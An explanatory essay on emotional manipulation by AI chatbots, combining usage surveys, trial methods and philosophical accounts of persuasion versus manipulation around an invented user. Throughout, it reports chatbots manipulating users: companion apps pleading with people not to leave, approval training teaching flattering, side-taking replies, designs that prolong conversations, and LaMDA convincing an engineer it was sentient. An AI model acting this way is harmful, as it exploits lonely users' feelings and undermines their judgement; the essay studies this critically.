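# Emotional Manipulation by AI Systems: Persuasion, Engagement and Dependence at Scale

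## What emotional influence by AI is and how it works

Emotional influence by AI is the effect that a chatbot has on its users' feelings. It can leave them calmer, angrier, more hopeful, or more attached to the chatbot itself. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever a person types or says. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which people also use for homework and spreadsheets. Others are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

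Friends, preachers and advertisers also change what people feel, so the debate about AI is over what kind of influence it has. Three terms are central to that debate. Persuasion offers a person reasons, including emotional ones, which the person can weigh and refuse. Manipulation influences a person in a way that fails to respect their judgement. In emotional governance, those who control institutions, media or technology shape what a whole population feels, or what others expect it to feel. These are working definitions, and all of them are disputed. Philosophers disagree about what counts as failing to respect a person's judgement, and "governance" implies that someone is in charge, although there may only be many companies selling similar products.

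An invented case helps test the definitions. A woman quarrels with her sister. That evening she writes about it to a chatbot, and she does the same every evening for two months. The replies comfort her. The software keeps everything she writes, so by the third week she no longer has to explain who anyone is. When she says goodnight, she gets a reply asking her to stay. She knows throughout that she is talking to a program. The case leaves open whether the sisters make up, what kind of product she is using and what the company intended, because a judgment could depend on any of these.

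### From a message to a mood

Suppose that one evening she types: "She hasn't rung. I suppose that's that." The message contains no word for a feeling, but the model has learned from many texts in which lines like this appear near sadness and consolation, and that association shapes its reply. Inferring a mood in this way is the first step, and it needs no separate emotion detector, though a company can add one. Speech carries more information, such as pace, pitch or a catch in the voice. A system that first turns speech into text loses most of that information, while one that processes the sound directly can use it. For now, most exchanges are written. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 86.6% of people who use these models at least weekly mainly get text replies, and 1% mainly voice. Whether any of this amounts to understanding another person's state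 of mind is still debated, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) note in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, but the replies can influence people either way.

The second step is the choice of tone. The same advice, say "write to her, don't wait", can come as a brisk instruction or after three sentences of sympathy. The tone depends on the model's training, standing instructions that the company writes and the user usually never sees, any personality setting the user has picked, and the conversation so far. Researchers use the term "relationship-seeking behaviour" for replies that invite a social bond by showing personality, simulated feeling or personal investment.

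Memory comes third. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it resends the earlier part of the current conversation with each new message. In products with a memory feature, it also stores notes about the user and adds them to later conversations, so a reply in week three can mention the wedding where the sisters last fell out. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues think memory contributes a lot to turning a series of chats into something that feels like a relationship. It gives the chats continuity and makes the system hard to replace, because a rival chatbot would have to start from nothing. On their account, the user's perception of a relationship is what matters, whether or not the system reciprocates.

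The fourth step happens outside the conversation. The company can collect users' reactions (a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, how long people stay, whether they come back or subscribe) and use them to retrain the model or to choose between two versions of the product. Usually the company adjusts one model for everybody rather than a separate copy for the woman, so this step fits the influence to what users in general respond to, while the first three fit it to her.

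Approval training, the best-known version of that fourth step, trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. The company shows people two replies to the same message and asks which they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second program to predict how a person would rate a new reply. The language model then produces many replies, the second program scores them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters like warm replies that take their side, the model learns to write more of them without anyone writing an instruction to do so. Companies use this method because it is good at getting models to follow instructions and answer politely. But Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the ratings typically come from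 brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product for months.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that what people want is neither stable nor independent of the model, though engineers who train models on those wants have generally assumed it is both. If sixty evenings of comfort change what the woman looks for in a conversation, those evenings are part of the reason she approves of them at the end.

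### Why people respond to machines socially

It takes surprisingly little to make people confide in a computer. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using simple preprogrammed rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Psychologists later tested this sort of reaction under controlled conditions. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues, in a line of work known as "computers are social actors", found that people preferred computers that matched their own personality, that became more like them over time and that flattered them. According to the resulting theory, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues summarise it, a machine must meet two conditions to prompt a social response. It must give social cues, such as a greeting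 or a joke, and it must seem to be the source of the communication and not just a channel for it. The second condition explains why people in the UK can spend almost five hours a day on their phones without befriending them, since a phone, unlike a chatbot, carries messages from other people.

The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996, needed care, which ELIZA did not. Its owner had to feed and tend a creature on a small screen, and the creature died if neglected. Owners knew that it was not sentient and grew attached to it anyway. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) revisits the work of the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who said that such objects push on our "evolutionary buttons", because people are disposed to respond to anything that seems to want care. A reply that asks the woman to stay appeals to the same disposition. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School,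 whom Karpas interviewed, has documented popular companion apps sending messages of this kind when users try to leave.

Most of the experiments behind all this lasted a single session, though. They explain her first evening a good deal better than her sixtieth.

### How many people use AI for emotional support, and on which products

Published estimates run from about a tenth of a population to more than two thirds, so it matters what each survey counted.

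In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Other nationally representative surveys of American adults, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collects, gave higher figures of 16% for companionship and 24% for mental health.

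In the UK, 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These figures come from a census-matched sample of 2,028 people whom Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited for a trial. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported that 31% of regular users, rather than of all adults, turned to language models for personal and emotional support, which included asking for help with decisions. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a comparison of seven countries, 59.0% of UK respondents used these models for emotional support. Users across the seven countries rated round-the-clock availability (4.26 out of 5) and low cost (4.12) highest.

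The UK's 4% daily figure is the closest match for someone like the woman in the case, who talks to a chatbot every evening. The yearly figure includes anyone who tried it once.

Figures for teenagers vary even more. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI "companion" at least once. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reported a study that put the share of adolescents who ask chatbots for such advice at almost one in five. The Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, surveyed 5,560 students between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. One finding from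 that survey may explain part of the spread. As the foundation's research head told Langreo (2026), in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, more than half of the students used AI when they had difficult emotions, but only a small proportion said that they used it to get help. A question with the word "help" or "advice" in it will miss most of them. (The students came from 21 schools, so the percentages may not carry over to the whole country.)

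People who turn to AI for companionship or emotional support mostly use general-purpose assistants. Among the UK adults who reported any companionship use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant for it and 5% a companion app, with more than one answer allowed. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) covers 354 people who use generative AI for emotional support, of whom 74.3% used ChatGPT, 19.5% Gemini and 7.9% Microsoft's Copilot.

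Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of UK adults had used an AI companion at some point, which looks unusually high. But nearly a third of those users had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% of them did so daily, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. Their question was probably also broad enough to include people who role-play with a character for fun and would never call that companionship.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 companion platforms. According to a rather old estimate from 2023, people spent four times as long with Character.ai's companions as with ChatGPT. Going by these figures, general-purpose assistants reach far more people, but companion apps may take up more of each user's day.

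### How to read a trial

Surveys can't show how chatbots affect people. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for companionship or when in distress were lonelier and more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts. Its researchers said they could not tell whether AI use was making students worse or whether students already in distress were turning to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who spoke to Chatterjee, suspects both are happening.

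A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. One group might have a month of evening conversations with a warm chatbot, while another does something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, income and everything else, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance comes from the treatment.

What the comparison group does affects what a trial can show. If that group talked to a chatbot about politics, the trial measures the effect of emotional conversations compared with political ones, not compared with using no chatbot. The number of people who drop out also matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week study in which 1,911 people completed the first survey and the researchers analysed 981. They had fixed their exclusion rules in advance, which is good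 practice, but one rule removed people who hardly used the chatbot, and those may well be the people who disliked it.

Studies measure feelings on different questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average of treated group} - \text{average of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

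Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire average 20 points with a standard deviation (SD) of 5, so about two thirds of people score between 15 and 25. If the chatbot group ends the month at 19 and the comparison group at 20, the chatbot group is 1 point lower, an effect of −0.2 SD. The typical person in the chatbot group is then less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. As a rough convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

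Effects in this field can be smaller still. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured one difference in emotional health of 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11. That interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, only just excludes zero. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the better-off group would have better emotional health about 52 times in 100.

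That is next to nothing for one person, but it can add up across a population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score worsened by 0.06 SD, the share of people below the cutoff for what used to be the worst 5% would rise to about 5.6%, or roughly 6,000 more people in every million. The same average could also arise if most people did not change and a few changed a great deal. We can't tell from the average alone which pattern occurred, or which group the woman would be in.

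## The case that it is ordinary persuasion

If the woman had called a friend that evening, the friend would have tried to change how she felt, and nobody would have questioned it. On one view, a chatbot that comforts her is doing the same kind of thing as the friend, or as a novelist who is paid to move strangers. The best arguments for this view come from writers who were mostly discussing other subjects (oratory, love affairs, robots, elections), so they may not fully apply to chatbots.

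### Feelings that respond to reasons

In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on public speaking, Aristotle defined emotions by what they are about. Anger is a response to an apparent insult, fear to a harm that seems close, and pity to misfortune that someone seems not to deserve. Any of these can be mistaken, and a person who learns that there was no insult has a reason to stop being angry. The modern philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are themselves a kind of judgement. Both views conflict with the idea that emotion is a force that gets round judgement, an idea that often leads people to distrust emotional appeals.

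Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, explains how such feelings can support a conclusion. His main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights in Akron, Ohio. She told the audience that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could do as much work as any man. On Dow's reconstruction, those facts give listeners grounds to admire what women contribute. Listeners who feel that admiration see society's treatment of women as unjust and become indignant. Their indignation supplies a premise for the conclusion that they should not oppose women's suffrage. A listener could follow the same steps without emotion, but Dow sees no reason to require that. He adds that a rule against emotive speech would give still more weight to the white, middle-class men whose contributions already dominate public debate.

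Dow approves of an emotional appeal only if listeners actually draw the inference, have good grounds for the emotion, and accept as true what the emotion presents, rather than merely entertain the thought. The feeling adds no evidence of its own, so the strength of the appeal depends on those grounds. In an example Dow borrows from the philosopher Michael Brady, a bull is charging across a field. Its horns and speed are the reasons to think it dangerous, and a walker's fear is not a further reason.

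Some of what a chatbot does can meet this standard. Aristotle advised speakers who wanted to calm an angry audience to show that the person they were angry with had acted involuntarily, or was very distressed about what had happened. Suppose the woman mentioned in passing that her sister had been up all night with a sick child. A reply that reminds her of this follows Aristotle's advice closely and gives her a real reason to be less angry.

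But many feelings don't seem to depend on beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* explains, Aristotle credited animals with emotions, and small children have them before they can reason. Adults who are drunk, sleepy or overwrought raise the same problem. Some scholars therefore read him as holding that an appearance of insult or danger is enough to cause an emotion, whatever the person believes. This is a problem for anyone defending chatbots, because a person typing to one at midnight after a quarrel may well be sleepy and overwrought, and a warm tone isn't a reason to believe or do anything.

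Dow can accept most of this. His argument requires only that some emotions be open to justification, and he says that whether a real audience reasons when it responds emotionally is an empirical question. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than a chatbot company would like. Emotional appeals can be persuasion in the full sense, but each one has to be shown to qualify.

### Influence among friends and lovers

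A bolder defence is that much good influence bypasses reflection. Sarah Buss made this argument in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sets it out in two parts. First, Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they leave the ability to choose, and therefore autonomy, intact. Second, she argues that an autonomous person would not refuse all such influence. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is romantic love. People who are courting hold things back and try to seem better than they are, and few would want a courtship without any of this.

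Buss uses "manipulation" more loosely here than people who mean it as a reproach. Shlomo Cohen also uses it broadly in a 2025 book, where he counts it as manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes better. He thinks social life depends on such manipulation. Patricia Greenspan is more cautious, but she too thinks autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships than elsewhere, though it still sets important limits on them. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. If she is correct, critics of chatbots would have to name the right that a chatbot's manipulation infringes.

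Seduction of a different kind is the most uncomfortable case for all of them. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* begins with a pickup artist demonstrating his technique on a waitress who has shown no interest in him. He asks questions that bring back feelings of attraction, then uses hypnotic methods to tie those feelings to his gestures and touches. He needn't threaten her or tell her anything false, but what he does still looks wrong. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* concludes more generally that some seduction is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone in desperate circumstances.

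Buss can still condemn the pickup artist on grounds other than autonomy. She accepts that people are sometimes obliged not to manipulate each other, and claims only that autonomy has relatively little to do with why. Her critics answer that her idea of autonomy is too narrow, since pressure or false beliefs make it harder for a person to reach the goals she has chosen, even if the final choice is hers. *Manipulation in Work and Play* points out that Gibert's examples of permissible manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people disagree about whether the tactics are acceptable.

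Buss's argument is strong enough to rule out a blanket ban on influence that bypasses reflection. It is harder to extend to chatbots, because lovers can influence each other in this way and both stand to lose by it. Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Friends and lovers have some idea what their terms are, but a chatbot user probably hasn't read the user agreement and may not know hers.

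### Adults and the company they keep

Perhaps it is nobody else's business if someone wants a machine for company. The philosopher John Danaher defends people who do. His critics think that robots can only fake the behaviour of a friend, and that engineers should therefore not try to build robot friends. Danaher (2019) argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* that robots can plausibly meet even Aristotle's demanding ideal, in which friends value each other's character and wish each other well for their own sake. Even if they can't, he argues, they can fill other roles that friends fill, and can complement and improve friendships between people.

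The charge of faking is less decisive than it sounds, because we also infer a human friend's feelings from what the friend does over the years. A defender can ask why consistent behaviour should count for so much in a friend and for nothing in a chatbot. Still, we have independent reason to think that other people have feelings, since they are built as we are, and a chatbot trained on human writing would produce affectionate words whether or not it had feelings. Caring about a friend also means caring how the friend's life goes, and it isn't clear that a chatbot has a life that can go well or badly.

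*It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree, so people could already have some degree of friendship with social robots. Danaher's fallback matters more in this case, though. The woman wants to talk at eleven at night and the chatbot is available, so she may not need an Aristotelian friend.

Two users interviewed by Tait (2026) in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* described having few alternatives to talking to a chatbot. A 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, whom Tait calls Vera, has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works a lot, and friends and family in another country. She is in what she describes as a romantic relationship with a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. She said her options were "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot." Rob, a software engineer, began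 his relationship with a chatbot while he was caring for two ill relatives and struggling himself. He told Tait he would "absolutely" have accepted if a good friend had offered to go for lunch and talk things over, but nobody had offered.

It's hard to conclude from these accounts that an outsider should have stopped either person. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for having an AI companion could do them more psychological harm than the companion does. Some trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least in the short run. In 2015, the writer Sarah Skwire raised a related worry about critics of advertising. She thought two economists had called certain sales practices manipulative because consumers went on to make choices the economists considered irrational. Anyone who says Vera can't really have chosen her companion similarly risks treating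 their own disagreement with her as proof that her thinking has gone wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also made this argument in October 2025, when he said the company's principle was to treat adult users like adults. He may be right, but OpenAI also earns money when adults choose its product.

The testimony has limits. Rob moderates an online forum about AI partners and wrote the software that runs his own, so he is not a typical user. People whose chatbot relationships went badly are also less likely to volunteer for a positive magazine feature. Tait also printed the chatbots' accounts of how much confidence their partners had gained. These should not count as evidence, because a model playing a devoted partner will produce devoted-sounding text.

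Vera's story also makes it less clear what it means to "choose" a companion. She started in 2023 with small tasks, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food, and told Tait that she hadn't set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened." Human friendships often begin that way too, so this alone doesn't defeat the argument. She and Rob also had few alternatives, but that doesn't defeat it either, because taking away someone's best available option doesn't give them a better one. It is more troubling that months of use may have helped shape what she now wants.

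Danaher (2018) raises a further difficulty in *Embracing the robot*. He discusses the film *Blade Runner 2049*, whose hero, K, owns and controls his artificial companion, Joi, and notes that there is a third party in the background. With a chatbot, the company rather than the user owns and controls the companion, and the user has only as much of it as the company continues to supply. An adult can accept that arrangement, but only if she knows about it.

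### Earlier alarms about persuasion

Fear of new persuaders is an old habit. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared being the target of advertising with being beset by demons that filled a man with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. By 1982 the philosopher Robert Arrington was arguing that advertisers very seldom manipulate anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics had vastly overestimated their power. (He agreed that some advertising is manipulative.)

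Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make a similar case about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they argue that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal are overblown. One of their reasons, listed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, is that personalised misinformation has had little effect on most of the people it was aimed at, because they don't pay attention to the messages. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay looked back at the elections of 2024 and concluded that the outsized effects people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

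This is useful evidence against treating a new capability as a measured effect, but it comes from a setting very unlike the woman's. Political messages compete for the attention of people who would rather be doing something else, whereas she opens the app herself and reads every reply. It may also be much easier to change how an upset person feels tonight than how she votes in November. Simon and Altay can answer that attention is only one obstacle, since they think mass persuasion is inherently difficult, and in *Generative AI and elections* they tell general readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems. Still, the 2023 paper called it unproven that AI would make personalised content more persuasive, and researchers have since measured considerable persuasive effects in conversations with chatbots, so the case for waiting for measurements has held up better than the paper's forecast.

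### The woman, her sister and the goodnight message

On this view, most of the woman's two months with the chatbot look innocent. Sympathy is a fitting response to a painful quarrel. Advice to write to her sister is still advice she can ignore, even when it follows three kind sentences. An attentive friend might also mention the wedding where they last fell out. A defender should worry more about replies that make her angrier, because the chatbot has heard only her side of the story. If it calls her sister selfish on that basis, it encourages indignation with little evidence to support it. That would be a mistake even though a loyal friend might make it too.

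The reply that asks her to stay is the hardest part, and the arguments give different answers. If Buss is right, it need not be wrong, since people who enjoy each other's company say "don't go yet" all the time. Gibert would ask which right it infringes, and there is no obvious candidate. It does worse by Dow's standard, because if it works, it works by suggesting that someone will be lonely when she leaves. She knows that she is talking to a program and may not believe this at all, yet she may still feel drawn to stay, much as people can fear a dog they know to be harmless. A thought she merely entertains can't give her a reason to stay. Defenders can still say that the message is permissible in the way that charm is, but not that it offered her a reason.

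Even on the most generous version of this view, some things remain wrong because they would be wrong between friends. A company shouldn't have its chatbot pretend to be human or make up things that a user's sister did. Nor should it have the chatbot emotionally blackmail the user by turning cold whenever she mentions calling her sister, or undermine her trust in her own judgement so that she relies on the chatbot's instead. An argument about what adults may choose also doesn't justify selling companion chatbots to children.

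## The case that it is manipulation

Asking the woman to stay gives her no reason to stay, and several philosophers would call such a message manipulation. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and this matters in practice because a company could be completely open about its messages, and so escape one charge of manipulation, while still playing on its users' guilt.

### Influence she can't see

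The most influential definition in AI research treats manipulation as hidden influence, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledges while pointing out problems with it. In the best-known version, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), you manipulate people when you influence their beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without their being aware of it, or when you keep them from becoming aware of it by undermining assumptions that are usually reliable. The usual method is to find and exploit a weakness in how someone makes decisions. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, includes that method in the definition, but *Online Manipulation* requires only that the influence be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't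 see.

The main example involves martinis. Suppose you love them but shouldn't drink, and your friends put several in front of you because they don't want to be the only ones drinking. You know what they are doing, so if you give in, they have tempted you without manipulating you. Suppose instead that other friends, who know you worry about your weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober and never learn of the plan. These friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that staying sober was the better choice.

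The purpose of the goodnight message can be hidden from the woman even though she can read every word of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues replied that smokers already understand roughly why the warnings are there. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce them so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would count as hidden. By the same reasoning, the goodnight message is manipulative if the company keeps it because it makes people stay longer and the woman takes it for friendliness, but not if she has guessed the company's motive.

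That last result is hard to accept. Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Mike conceals nothing. Susser and colleagues say that someone in Janice's position either can't resist, in which case her father has coerced her, or can resist and has acted on a bad reason. Neither description seems right, because she could have gone to New York, and her father seems to have done more than give her a poor argument. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds a case closer to chatbots. Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She begins to have doubts, even though she knows exactly why she is seeing the advertisements.

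Klenk also objects that, on this view, influence no longer counts as manipulation if the victim sees through it. That puts part of the responsibility on her, and it suggests that governments should educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues have a decent answer, because they distinguish successful manipulation from "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company could engage in such a practice even if the woman saw through it. Zaire remains a problem for their view even with this distinction.

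### Feelings the influencer thinks are mistaken

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed a different definition, on which manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. These ideals include having true beliefs, attending to what matters for the choice, and having emotions that suit the situation. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls the theory "influencer-centered" because it depends on the influencer's own view of the ideals. Shakespeare's Iago clearly fits the definition, since he works Othello into a jealous rage over an affair that Iago knows never happened.

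If a designer writes the goodnight message knowing that nobody will be sitting up alone after the woman leaves, and hoping that users will feel bad about going, he is doing what Iago does on a much smaller scale. The attempt counts as manipulation even if she doesn't fall for it. But most of the replies she gets have no such author. Nobody at the company has heard of her sister, so if a reply makes her angrier than the quarrel deserves, nobody has judged the anger to be mistaken, and the reply can't be manipulation on Noggle's original definition. Other philosophers, including Barnhill, avoid this result by asking whether the feeling really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

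Mike's case is a problem for Noggle too. Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so as he sees it he is correcting her emotions, yet he still looks like a manipulator. Nagging doesn't fit the theory well either, since a teenager can nag his parents for a phone without causing them any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to define manipulation as causing a mistake, which can be a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. That would cover the woman if she thinks she ought to be asleep and stays another twenty minutes because of the message. It is less convincing about the parents, who may have sensibly decided to buy the phone to stop the nagging.

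### Not caring about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively when he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something but disregards whether his method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for it. For example, a car salesman might tell a customer, "Imagine what your colleagues will think when they see you in this car." Even if the salesman believes that the car suits the customer, he is manipulative because he would have used the line whether or not it showed the customer a reason to buy.

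Companies that test their products on users can come very close to this description. A company might show half its users a plain "goodnight" and the other half a plea to stay, then keep whichever version leads to more messages. Nobody has to wish the woman harm. The company wants her to stay, and it chooses the words without considering whether they point to a reason for staying. Approval training is less clear-cut, since raters may prefer a reply because it reminds them of something relevant, such as the sick child who kept the sister up all night.

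The problem with this definition is that it also covers a lot of ordinary behavior. People dress up for a date or an interview to make an impression, and hardly anyone asks whether a good jacket reveals a reason to like its wearer. A father who hums to a frightened toddler isn't giving her a reason to be calm. Klenk agrees that some of what parents do with young children is manipulation, but he suspects that it is often permissible, because on his view an act isn't wrong just because it is manipulative. So a critic who uses his definition can show quite easily that a company manipulates its users, but still has to show that it wrongs them.

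### Pressure on a need

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about informed consent in medicine, placed manipulation between persuading people and forcing them. In their 1986 example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have meant an awkward scene. The philosopher Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if it plays on some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

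A need for company late at night is an obvious weakness of this kind. On any one evening the pressure is slight, since the woman can close the app and feel only a little rude. It would be much greater if she had stopped talking to anyone else. A firm that sends the same message to everyone may not know which users can easily ignore it and which will find it very hard to resist.

Most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure, so they don't have to explain Iago. A harder case for them is a friend who says she will be hurt if you miss her father's funeral. She puts pressure on you to go, and it works because you need her friendship, but few people would call it manipulation. Her hurt would be real and a reasonable response to your absence.

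### Does the feeling fit the facts?

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when the facts warrant it, such as anger at a real insult. A useful test of whether emotional influence is manipulative is whether the emotion it produces is fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, making someone feel guilty about what she is planning may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

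The woman's guilt about leaving would be fitting if her leaving wronged or hurt somebody. Going to bed wrongs nobody, and if the chatbot has no feelings, it cannot be hurt. Whether an AI system could have feelings is an open question, but it hardly matters here. An ordinary chatbot does no work on a conversation between messages, so even one with feelings would not spend the night missing her.

Fear is easier to get wrong. If a chatbot suggests to a user that her sister may never speak to her again after a quarrel, her fear is fitting only if something in the quarrel points that way. It isn't enough for each statement to be true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. Similarly, a chatbot that brought up every true grievance from two months of stored notes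 could make the sister look far worse than she is.

Affection is more complicated, because people can be fond of books, houses and old cars without making any mistake. The woman may reasonably be fond of something that has helped her through a difficult time. Her affection is misplaced only if it includes the belief that the chatbot is fond of her too. When the chatbot asks her to stay, it encourages that belief.

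The test can't settle every case, because readers weep over characters who never existed and don't complain that the novelist has wronged them. A manipulator can also use a warranted emotion. Susser and colleagues describe someone who wears down a partner in an argument by bringing up an unrelated matter from the week before that the partner still feels guilty about. The guilt may be warranted, but it has no bearing on the argument. So we have to ask both whether the facts warrant a feeling and whether it is relevant to the choice. To explain why this kind of manipulation can feel like a violation, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. The plea to stay, for example, probably works best on considerate people.

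### Manipulation without a manipulator

Perhaps nobody wrote the plea. The model could have picked it up from novels and messages between lovers, and training could have made it more likely. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a real case in which Google's chatbot LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, one of the company's engineers, that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. If manipulation requires an intention, it isn't obvious who had one.

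Companies sometimes intend to prolong conversations, as with Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot explicitly designed to increase the number of turns in each one. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation requires some kind of intention, because people expect accidents to shape their choices but don't expect anyone to meddle with them. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how you bring it about, even if you aren't aware that you want it. Kate Manne supports this with the story of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan can manipulate people, a company can do so without ever writing down a plan to make users feel guilty. If it learns from its own data that a chatbot's plea keeps people up at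 night and leaves the plea in, it can no longer call the effect an accident.

Carroll and colleagues look at the training process instead. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to affect people in some way if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram of what causes what. For a chatbot whose company uses approval training, part of it might look like this:

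$$\text{reply} \rightarrow \text{user's mood} \rightarrow \text{user's rating} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

A system's reply affects the user's mood, and the mood affects the reward, so there is an incentive to change that mood. If training rewards results over months, there is also an incentive to change users in lasting ways, for instance by making them easier to please. These incentives can arise without anyone intending them. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and a system could also behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

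They therefore add intent, which they define without any claim about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts the same definition and stresses that the planning needn't resemble a human's. This criterion is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as one odd reply from a system still trying things out. One possible check is to change the circumstances. If pleas to stay began to drive users away and the system switched to another way of keeping them, that would look like planning. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

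It is unclear how much the woman would have to know about the system for its influence not to be covert. On this account, influence is persuasion if she knows about it and willingly accepts it, but she could know that she is talking to a program without knowing anything about how the company trained it. Her mood before the first conversation is a poor baseline for assessing harm, because people get over quarrels anyway. A better one is how she would have been without the chatbot, but that depends on whether she would have rung a friend, used a colder chatbot or lain awake. Somebody also has to decide whether staying angry with her sister is a harm at all.

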